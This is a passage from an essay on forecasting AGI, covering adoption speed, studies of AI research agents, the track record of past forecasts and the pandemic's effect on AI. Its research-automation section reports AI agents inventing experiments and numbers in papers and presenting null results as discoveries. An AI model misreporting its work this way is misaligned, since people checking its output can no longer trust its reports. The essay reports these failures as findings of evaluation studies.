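His predictions about machine learning are more mixed. He expected the popular press to be reporting the end of the deep-learning era by 2020. He also predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be. But language models are themselves deep learning, so he was wrong about where the advance would come from, and that matters more for forecasts of AGI than his being right that one was coming.

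A reader objected to Brooks that technologies now spread faster than cars did. He replied that people had made the same mistake in all his other examples, but this dismisses the objection too quickly. AI companies' revenue passed $100 billion a year within about four years of ChatGPT's release, so at least the early part of adoption has been much faster than his 20 years. However, customers can pay for AI without reorganising their work around it, and that reorganisation was the slow part with electricity.

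Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more careful version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations, more than the technology, will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and his colleagues also want to know which trials could safely be faster, and how regulators would have to change.

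Two of them had set out much of this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they meant that AI is a tool and not something like a separate species. They did not mean that it is unimportant, since they counted electricity and the internet as normal too.

Their main opponents hold that a superintelligent AI would overcome such obstacles. The two sides disagree about how much of the delay comes from a shortage of intelligence. A more intelligent AI could design a better drug trial, but it couldn't find out in a week whether a drug is safe to take for five years, unless simulations became good enough to replace the patients. Even then, it couldn't make a regulator accept the simulations.

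All of this is evidence about when hospitals and other employers will adopt AGI, not about when it will first exist. Slow adoption is also least likely to hold back AI research itself, because AI companies can use their own models immediately. Nothing that has happened in 2026 counts against the argument that the economy will change slowly, but people often use that argument against forecasts it doesn't contradict.

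### Work that nobody can check automatically

Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason to doubt that AI will soon automate research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

Part of the problem is that models are unreliable. In Humanity's First Exam, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. The test somewhat exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But it also shows that models often fail at tasks they can do, so their best performance is a poor guide to what they will do unsupervised.

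By 2023, LeCun had made this into a general argument against language models. If each step in an answer has a chance *e* of going wrong, and mistakes are never corrected, the chance of completing *n* steps correctly is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A model with 97% accuracy per step would complete 20 steps 54% of the time, but 100 steps only 5% of the time. This argument implies that long tasks should have stayed out of reach, but the length of tasks AI can complete has grown faster than ever.

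The flaw in LeCun's calculation is that it assumes nothing corrects a mistake. A coding agent can run its program, see it fail and try again, so its errors don't have to pile up. But an agent can correct an error only if something reveals it. If an agent chooses a dull research question or misinterprets an experiment, no error message appears, and LeCun's calculation may still apply.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' work.

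The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the original authors' ideas, but tested them on small or artificial data sets, found no effect and presented this as a discovery. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which spotted many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

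The test covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, and several of the researchers who designed the test were already sceptical of rapid automation. But repeating one project with a different company's model and software produced nearly all the same failures, so a single badly designed agent doesn't explain them. Other AI systems have had papers accepted by a conference and a workshop, but developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review is also erratic. When a leading conference had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them.

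Scientists at US national laboratories set a similar test in physics, chemistry and other fields. Each contributed an unpublished idea for following up a paper and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and Welleck (2026) reports in *Into the Unknown* that none of the 135 met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, usually because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Invented results are a more serious problem than unmet conditions for anyone hoping to leave research to machines, since people would have to check everything.

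AI agents seem to struggle with judgment even when the final result is easy to measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The agents could measure their progress and spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains.

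AI models do better at research when someone else supplies the question. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Most human researchers would also fail that test. Hall and Myers also mention an analysis in which AI's skill at directing its own experiments had doubled every three months since December 2025 and passed that of human experts. If that measure is sound, the gap in judgment may be closing, at least for experiments.

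Being able to check the answer isn't the whole explanation either. OpenAI reported in November that its agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks to do with running models, where a computer can presumably test the result. The 46% success rate also implies a time horizon of about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's highest figure. The gap may exist because OpenAI's own work is messier than METR's tests.

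These failures may seem to conflict with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. She was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

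AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do all of it. Suppose a project takes a human team ten weeks, six for engineering and four for choosing questions and interpreting results. If an AI with no judgment did all the engineering instantly, the project would take four weeks, making it 2.5 times as fast. To speed it up further, the AI would have to take over some of the work of choosing questions and interpreting results.

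The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 therefore depend on judgment improving about as fast as engineering has. That will be hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, because a new research direction may take months to show whether it works, which leaves few attempts to learn from. Skill at engineering may carry over to judgment, or AI may learn to grade research well enough to train on its own grades. AI reviewers noticed the faults in the agents' papers, which is modest evidence that AI could learn to grade this well. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with stronger models, so this part of the sceptical case may be settled before 2030.

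## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Sceptics and people who expect AGI soon can both point to forecasts that went badly wrong. The best-known mistakes of the 1950s and 1960s were predictions that AI would advance far sooner than it did. In the last few years, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Forecasts that came too early

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about 50 years a computer would be able to pass for a person in 30% of five-minute typed conversations. No program could do this in 2000, though language models have since passed tests of this kind. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would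 be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Armstrong, Sotala and Óhéigeartaigh studied five famous statements about AI's future, including the Dartmouth proposal, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident. But famous predictions are a biased sample, because people remember the bold ones. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

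*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a broader collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, such as the middle of a range. The dates were often 50 years apart. Yet 34 of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong in mid-career. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life, which is evidence against the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

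Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, came from a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they thought a column showed who was an expert when it actually showed how each person had reached a date. Several people, including Rodney Brooks, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. This suggests that AGI researchers were more optimistic, but the figures don't measure which group was more accurate.

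Several of today's forecasts also fall in the 16-to-25-year range. Sutton's median in 2015 and Irpan's in 2020 were both 25 years away, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave dates 21 and 24 years away. This is a reason to ask how a forecaster arrived at the number, though the forecasts may still be right.

Armstrong and Sotala had other reasons to expect AGI forecasts to be poor. People learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AGI has had that chance. People are also better at predicting how long hard work will take than when someone will have a new idea, but forecasts that extend trends in computing assume that AGI needs only hard work and no new ideas.

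### Forecasts that came too late

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than either group expected on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems.

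People who write tests for AI have made the same mistake. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in December 2024, when models could solve 2% of them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who later joined the project, describes a feeling at the launch that models would not get past 5% for years. Within months, models were solving 10% to 25% of the problems.

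Todd's October 2026 review covers the 18 months after he published his case for AGI by 2030. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and made formal, if rushed, forecasts. In the review, he compared the results with his own forecasts, with typical forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts and the public, and with surveys and statements by company leaders.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
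|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
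| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Three of Todd's own panel forecasts were within the ranges he had given, and two were far too low. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

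He gave two reasons for his misses. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he had often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated each percentage point on a test as an equal step. Progress had been steady on a scale where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

### Do the original forecasts support Todd?

They mostly do on mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected a problem of this kind to be solved in 27 years. The date of 2054 comes from the following year's survey, which AI Impacts published after a long delay as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were less pessimistic. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI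 would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. These are seven famous problems chosen in 2000. The experts also gave a 10% chance by 2027, so Todd was slightly more pessimistic than the typical expert on this question.

The figures for work are weaker evidence. The same experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those points would give about 5.4% at the end of 2025, close to the actual 5.7%.

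Not everyone underestimated how well AI would score on the tests. The volunteers in Dean and Lifland's survey, who mostly expected AGI soon, made their forecasts around the start of 2025. Epoch AI found that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Months after the survey, Todd expected a FrontierMath score of only 32% by the end of 2026. The volunteers' forecast was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test but fairly close on most others.

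Company leaders' forecasts look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September, the website had settled five prominent predictions and counted four as misses. These included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Altman was probably wrong by only a few months, since many programmers found agents extremely useful by early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. The website collects the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely than most to be extreme.

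At least one detailed forecast predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. Other ways of averaging the same predictions gave up to 84%. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

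Todd's result also depends on the period and the measures. It covers only eighteen months, when AI was improving unusually fast. Three of the six measures in the table are about mathematics or programming, where AI has advanced most, so their results are closer to one big surprise than to three separate ones. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, including Todd, were right. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found a similar split in Metaculus forecasts, which had been too low for test scores but too high for computing power and, to a lesser extent, for economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones "just right" overall, about six years after the survey.

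Todd also has a stake in the answer. Critics had accused him of believing company hype, and he argues in his review that he had expected too little progress. 80,000 Hours, which published his original article, encourages people to take up careers reducing the risks from AI. In his favour, he gave exact figures for his worst misses.

### How forecasters changed their minds

Individual forecasters have mostly moved their dates earlier. In 2015 Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance by 2045, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Those figures imply that the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is about 0.4% until 2045 and then jumps to 11%. Irpan later called their spacing "absurdly skewed". In 2020 Irpan moved the 10% date ten years earlier and the 50% date five years earlier, but kept the 90% date at 2070. The new dates imply a yearly chance of 0.7% until 2035 and about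 6% after that.

Irpan made the change during the first year of the pandemic but attributed it to developments in research. Machine learning had surprised Irpan more often than expected, and better tools seemed likely to keep speeding up research. Irpan also now expected computing power to account for 65% of progress towards AGI, up from 50%. Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, had, like Sutton, expected computers to need about another decade to beat the best Go players, but AlphaGo did it within two years.

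Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, has predicted one advance too early and, by his own later judgment, another too late. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. He also thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023, after seeing what the newest language models could do, he shortened this to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

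The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys changed their minds at about the same time as Hinton. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and their date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, according to DailyAI. Some of this could be due to the wider range of researchers invited in 2023, but Hinton's change of mind suggests that much of it was a real change in opinion.

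Forecasters who keep changing their estimates in the same direction because fast progress surprises them may be reacting too slowly to it. Someone who gives AGI a 25% chance by 2030 but fully expects to say 35% next year should say 35% now, because they already believe the evidence will point that way. But most of the recent changes could have a single cause, the unexpected success of language models, and one surprise doesn't show that the next one will be in the same direction.

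### From test scores to AGI

A forecaster who was right about FrontierMath may be wrong about AGI. Models can score 94% on the test and still be bad at choosing research questions, so the result is compatible with most views about when AGI will come.

Some invented numbers show how much such a result should count. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance by 2030. They think that models would have a 90% chance of mastering FrontierMath by now if AGI were that close, and a 50% chance if it were further off. Once models have mastered it, the chance of AGI by 2030 should rise to

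0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 37.5%

This is a real change, but far from proof. If the forecaster thought the test equally easy to master either way, the result should not change the forecast.

Skill at forecasting may not carry over either. Superforecasters earned their reputation on fairly near-term questions about politics and world events, yet they did worse than experts on AI. AI systems can now match the best human forecasters on standard questions, but the question of when AGI will arrive is far from standard. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that researchers still need to find out how quickly the systems' forecasting ability declines on less standard questions.

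*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives some grounds for optimism about forecasting. Computer hardware and solar power have improved regularly over long periods, even though nobody could predict the individual breakthroughs. This supports using trends to forecast measurable AI skills a year or two ahead, though recent forecasts of this kind have been too cautious. Forecasts of AGI deserve less weight because they also depend on a guess about which skills AI still lacks.

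### Scoring a 25% forecast

A common way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 25% forecast of AGI by some date has a squared error of (0.25 − 0)², or 0.0625, if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

| Forecast | Error if AGI doesn't arrive by the date | Error if it does |
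|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If AGI doesn't arrive, the 5% forecast will score better than the 25% one, which will score better than the 50% one. That wouldn't show that 5% was the right forecast, just as rolling a die and not getting a six doesn't show that a six was impossible. On average, the 25% forecast scores better than the 50% one whenever the true chance is below 37.5%.

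Judging the accuracy of someone's 25% forecasts requires many of them. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes two qualities that improve a Brier score. Calibration means that events given a 25% chance happen about a quarter of the time, and resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. If a forecaster gave 25% to each of 20 unrelated events, about five should happen. If ten or more did, the forecaster's probabilities were almost certainly too low, since this would happen only about 1.4% of the time if each event really had a 25% chance.

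AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can run this test on forecasts of it. Asking thousands of researchers doesn't help, because a single event will settle all their forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 50%. If it doesn't arrive by then, someone who had trusted both equally should favour the first by only 60 to 40, because that outcome was 1.5 times as likely on the first forecast (75% against 50%).

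More confident forecasts can be tested more severely. In their November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates earlier and said a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Suppose one of them gives this an 80% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. If it happens, the evidence will favour the forecaster by eight to one, and if it doesn't, it will favour the sceptic by 4.5 to one. The result will be much weaker evidence if governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, because the forecast assumes they won't.

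## How could a pandemic bring AGI nearer, or push it back?

In 2020 and 2021 many people wrote that COVID-19 was speeding up AI. They usually meant that businesses were adopting it faster or investors were putting more money into it. The claim that the pandemic brought AGI itself nearer rests on commentary, and even the commentators discussed here did not make it outright.

### Who thought the pandemic was speeding up AI?

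In March 2021, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson said in Stanford HAI's *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021) that AI was in the early stages of a long growth trend and that "the pandemic is accelerating that trend", especially in biotechnology. He said that in 2020 AI moved faster from the laboratory into commercial use, a claim about technology that already existed. He also told Fortune (2021) that the pandemic was only "part of what drove" a jump in funding for AI drug discovery.

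Other economists expected more automation. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia discussed the subject with three colleagues in a webinar, and Darden, the university's business school, published extracts. Korinek thought the pandemic was accelerating changes already under way. Daron Acemoglu said that lockdowns had made workers harder to get, so firms were replacing them with AI. Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that robots don't catch the coronavirus or need to keep their distance, which makes human labour less attractive. They debated jobs, inequality and the power of large technology companies, and gave no dates for AGI.

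Bloomberg Opinion's *Coronavirus will finally give artificial intelligence its moment* argued in 2020 that the pandemic would give companies more data to train their algorithms on, because remote working was pushing their data into the cloud and online shopping was producing more data about customers. The columnist still thought natural conversation with a computer was some way off, and ChatGPT came out about two and a half years later.

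In *The pandemic is fast-tracking the adoption of smarter, stronger A.I*, Kahn (2020) quoted a consultant, Ahmer Inam, who said the pandemic was "fast-tracking adoption of stronger A.I." Inam was talking about reinforcement learning in simulators, though people often use "strong AI" to mean something like AGI. Most business systems learned from past data, which had become a poor guide because of lockdowns. A system that practises in a simulator can prepare for situations that haven't happened yet. One of Inam's simulators helped a logistics company plan its routes.

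People who expected AGI soon gave other reasons. Charles Simon, an entrepreneur who develops AGI software, predicted in *Artificial general intelligence*, an article published by INFORMS in August 2020, that AGI would emerge within the decade. He cited faster computers, companies' efforts and progress in neuroscience. He also argued that only a small part of the human genome describes the brain, so a program of less than 75 megabytes could represent a newborn's brain. The article doesn't mention the pandemic.

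Gary Grossman, of the public relations firm Edelman, came closer when he wrote in a VentureBeat column in about 2021 that record spending on AI was yielding results that brought AGI nearer. He didn't mention the pandemic either, and he supported an early date partly with McKinsey's primer, which had relied on Sutton's 2015 estimate.

Brynjolfsson's and Grossman's claims combine into an argument that COVID-19 brought AGI nearer: the pandemic raised investment, and investment leads to AGI. The conclusion could be false even if both claims are true, because the money the pandemic added may have gone to other kinds of AI.

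### From office software to general AI

The argument runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Businesses adopted existing AI sooner than they otherwise would have.
- More money and people went into AI.
- Leading laboratories developed more general abilities sooner.

Suppose a company responded to lockdown by buying software that reads invoices and updates its databases, one of the Bloomberg columnist's examples. The purchase would have brought AGI nearer only if the seller, such as UiPath, or its investors spent some of the money on research into general abilities instead of better invoice reading. That spending would also have had to buy chips or researchers' time that would not otherwise have gone into such research. If the supply of both was fixed, extra money would only have raised their price. The whole market for this software was worth about $850 million in 2019,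 so it could not have paid for much AGI research.

Cloud computing is a more direct way the pandemic could have brought AGI nearer. Google's parent company owned DeepMind, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Extra profits from the cloud could pay for research at these laboratories, and extra data centres could train their models. But a shortage of money was probably not what held the two companies back, because each was earning tens of billions of dollars a year before the pandemic, far more than any training run then cost.

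The effect would also have to be large. With training compute growing roughly fourfold a year, a permanent 20% increase above the trend would bring each later model forward by less than two months. A lasting change in the growth rate would matter more. If compute grew fivefold a year instead of fourfold for five years, the largest models would end up with three times as much compute, putting them about ten months ahead of the original trend.

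Faster adoption may have no lasting effect. A retailer that installed a customer-service bot in 2020 instead of 2023 gave the bot's seller three extra years of revenue, but by 2024 the seller's income might have been the same either way. AGI would come sooner only if the early revenue paid for something that lasted, such as a data centre or a better training method.

### What could have sped research up?

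The most common answer was demand for automation. In *5 ways COVID-19 is changing the future*, Havrda, Afanasjeva and Millership (2020) expected companies to automate accounting, marketing and human resources as well as manual work. They also thought countries would bring production home after supply chains failed, and use robots to keep costs down. All three worked at GoodAI, a company founded to develop general AI, but they did not predict when AGI would arrive.

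A company that wants to automate one job has little reason to pay for a machine that can do every job, but a crisis may be an exception. Kahn wrote that in a crisis a factory can retrain a worker to assemble ventilators instead of carburettors, or a shop can send a marketing executive to stack shelves, but that robots were nowhere near that flexible. Some managers may have concluded that they needed more adaptable machines, though others may have decided that it was safer to keep people.

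Low interest rates are a more plausible way for the pandemic to have sped up long-term research. Central banks cut rates close to zero in early 2020, which made distant profits more valuable to investors. A dollar due in 15 years is worth 64 cents today at an interest rate of 3%, and 86 cents at 1%, an increase of a third. Any profits from AGI research would be similarly distant, but so would those from many other ventures, some of which competed with AI laboratories for engineers. Rates then rose sharply in 2022, before most of the spending on large language models, so low rates can't explain much of that spending.

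The amount of data grew dramatically, but the new data was mostly not the kind used to train language models. Online card spending was 13% higher in January 2020 than a year earlier and 80% higher in May, according to Bank of America figures quoted by the Bloomberg columnist. Purchase records help retailers recommend products, but language models learn mainly from text.

Remote work may have helped researchers collaborate. Havrda and colleagues noticed that people around them had become much more open to working with distant colleagues, and they expected preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, to spread results faster. Preprints could speed up AI less than medicine, because AI researchers were already posting most of their papers. Online conferences probably helped people who couldn't afford the flights or get a visa, but prevented the chance meetings that start new projects.

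### What could have slowed it down?

*The Impact of COVID-19 on the ML Research Field* (Hwang, 2020) described several ways the pandemic might hold AI back. Tim Hwang, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), expected a recession to make companies, universities and funders choose between techniques they could apply quickly and more speculative research, or cut research altogether. A company that moved its researchers from long-term projects to products would have sped up AI adoption but delayed AGI.

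The pandemic could also make investors hesitate. The market-research firm ABI Research reported that AI venture funding fell by about a third in 2020, although other counts showed AI investment rising. It mainly blamed the pandemic, because lockdowns interrupted deals and investors were waiting for the economy to settle. Some start-ups put off raising money until 2021, which delays research less than losing the money would.

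Hwang also worried that fear of travel might keep researchers away from conferences even after lockdowns ended, and that visa limits might stop them from moving between countries. A student who couldn't take up a doctoral place in 2020 would have done most of their research several years later, so this kind of damage would not show up in the statistics for 2020.

Laboratory closures affected some researchers more than others. People training language models could work from home using remote data centres, but roboticists needed access to their robots. The pandemic may therefore have shifted research towards language models just because that work could continue. School closures reduced the working time of parents in every field.

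Factory closures and a surge in demand for electronics contributed to a worldwide chip shortage, which could have made training more expensive. A contributor to The Hill described companies and government agencies using graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, for COVID-19 research, and saw this as necessity driving invention. But processors being used for virus research were not available to train general models. Some AI work that was useful in a pandemic also had little to do with general intelligence. For example, Havrda and colleagues mention a program from the Chinese company Baidu that was said to predict the structure of a virus's RNA in 27 seconds instead of 55 minutes.

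Most of these obstacles slowed progress at once and then eased, whereas extra revenue takes years to turn into data centres and then into better models. A poor 2020 followed by a strong 2021 could therefore mean either that the pandemic helped AI overall or that it only delayed a year's work.

### Winter, reshuffle or spring

Hwang turned these possibilities into three scenarios and proposed signs by which people could tell them apart.

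| Scenario | What happens | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| AI "winter" | Recession ends spending on speculative research, and the field shrinks | Fewer papers, fewer new pairs of co-authors, fewer job postings |
| Reshuffled agenda | Researchers publish about as much but change subject | Smaller shares of papers on reinforcement learning and fairness; less about ethics in companies' press releases on AI |
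| AI "spring" | The virus creates demand for AI despite the weak economy | More papers, more job postings, more money raised by AI companies |

Hwang's "spring" requires only that investment in research continue at its pre-pandemic level while hiring and applications grow. None of his signs measures what AI systems can do, so even a clear "spring" would not show that AGI was any closer.

CSET put several of these measures to volunteer forecasters on its website Foretell, whose archive RAND now keeps.

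| Measure | Period | Crowd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers on the main preprint server | July–September 2020 | 10,793 | 10,808 |
| The same | July–December 2021 | 1% chance of fewer than 26,000 | Fewer than 26,000 |
| US job postings requiring machine-learning skills | July–September 2020 | 37,271 | 39,364 |
| The same | July–December 2021 | 9% chance of more than 130,000 | More than 130,000 |
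| Money raised by private US technology companies | July–December 2020 | $73.7 billion | $59.0 billion |
| Share of US companies' press releases on AI that mention ethics | 2021 | 21% chance of 3% to 4.5% | 3% to 4.5% |

The forecasters did not expect much of an AI winter. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020), they gave a 9% chance of 8,000 papers or fewer in the third quarter of 2020. Their forecast for that quarter was almost exactly right, but they were badly wrong about the end of 2021. The result in the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) archive implies that researchers were then posting papers at a rate no more than about 20% higher than in the third quarter of 2020.

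U.S. job postings requiring machine learning skills appeared at a rate at least 65% higher in the second half of 2021 than in the third quarter of 2020, according to figures in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many U.S. job postings requiring machine learning skills will be published* (2021). Some of this increase was a recovery, since Stanford HAI reports that American AI job postings fell in 2020.

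Counting papers seems a poor way to tell whether the pandemic changed the pace of progress. Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasts had been too low for test scores but too high for the number of papers. Companies may have been hiring researchers without letting them publish. On a related question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative warned that paper counts can understate research when a field becomes less open, citing an analysis in which American industry's demand for AI researchers was rising but its publications were not.

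The other two measures are harder to interpret. The funding total in CSET Foretell covers all kinds of technology company, and only deals recorded within 30 days. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. corporate press releases about AI* (2020) gives no figure for earlier years, so it can't show whether companies lost interest in ethics. The job postings make a lasting winter very unlikely. They are consistent with a spring but don't show whether researchers changed what they were working on.

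### Comparing with a world that had no pandemic

AI was already growing before the pandemic, so a rise after March 2020 doesn't show that the pandemic caused it. The rise has to be compared with the earlier trend. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) do this by calculating a "trend departure". They project past values forward, subtract the projection from the actual or forecast value, and divide by the size of the projection's 95% confidence interval. In 2019, for example, trade between the US and China was $109 billion below its projection and the interval was $71 billion, so trade departed from its trend by about 1.5 times the interval. Dividing by the interval keeps ordinary fluctuations in an erratic series from looking like a change in the trend.

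Foretell's crowd forecast how far several measures would depart from their trends, in results reported in October 2020. Remote jobs for software engineers scored 5.2, an enormous departure. Fundraising by private technology companies scored 0.3, job postings for machine learning scored 0, and skilled-worker visas at big technology companies scored −0.3, slightly below trend. The crowd therefore expected the pandemic to transform where programmers worked but have little effect on AI funding or hiring, though its hiring forecast proved too cautious.

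Whether the pandemic appears to have sped up progress can depend on the growth rate assumed for the years before it. For example, if a hypothetical measure stood at 100 in 2019 and had been growing by 30% a year, the projection for 2022 would be 220. An actual value of 250 would be 14% above that, or about six months ahead. But if the earlier growth rate was really 35%, the projection would be 246, and the apparent effect would almost disappear. Deep learning had been the leading method for less than a decade when the pandemic began, so there were few earlier years from which to estimate a trend.

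Even a clear departure from the earlier trend could have a cause other than the pandemic. Researchers at OpenAI published their work on scaling laws in January 2020, before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and the company described GPT-3 that May. Work on both began before lockdown, and both gave laboratories a strong reason to train larger models. Nvidia also launched a new generation of AI chips in May, after years of design work. ABI Research thought that the trade dispute between the US and China had discouraged some investment in 2020, so the virus did not cause all of the fall that it counted.

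One way to separate these causes is to compare parts of AI that the pandemic affected to different degrees. If COVID-19 caused extra investment, the increase should be largest where the virus created the most demand, and Brynjolfsson reported especially large increases in health care and pharmaceuticals. This comparison is much harder to make for AGI because only a few laboratories were training the largest models, and they all faced the pandemic at the same time and could read the same papers on scaling.

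## Did money, researchers and businesses move into AI faster during the pandemic?

The fullest figures for the pandemic's first year come from the AI Index, a yearly collection of data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) put corporate investment in AI at $67.9 billion worldwide in 2020, about 40% more than in 2019. Investment had grown by only about 12% the year before. Brynjolfsson, who sits on the index's steering committee, saw the pandemic as accelerating a long trend. Stanford HAI was more cautious in the index's summary, concluding only that the pandemic had not significantly harmed AI hiring or private investment, since both grew.

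### What the 40% rise counted

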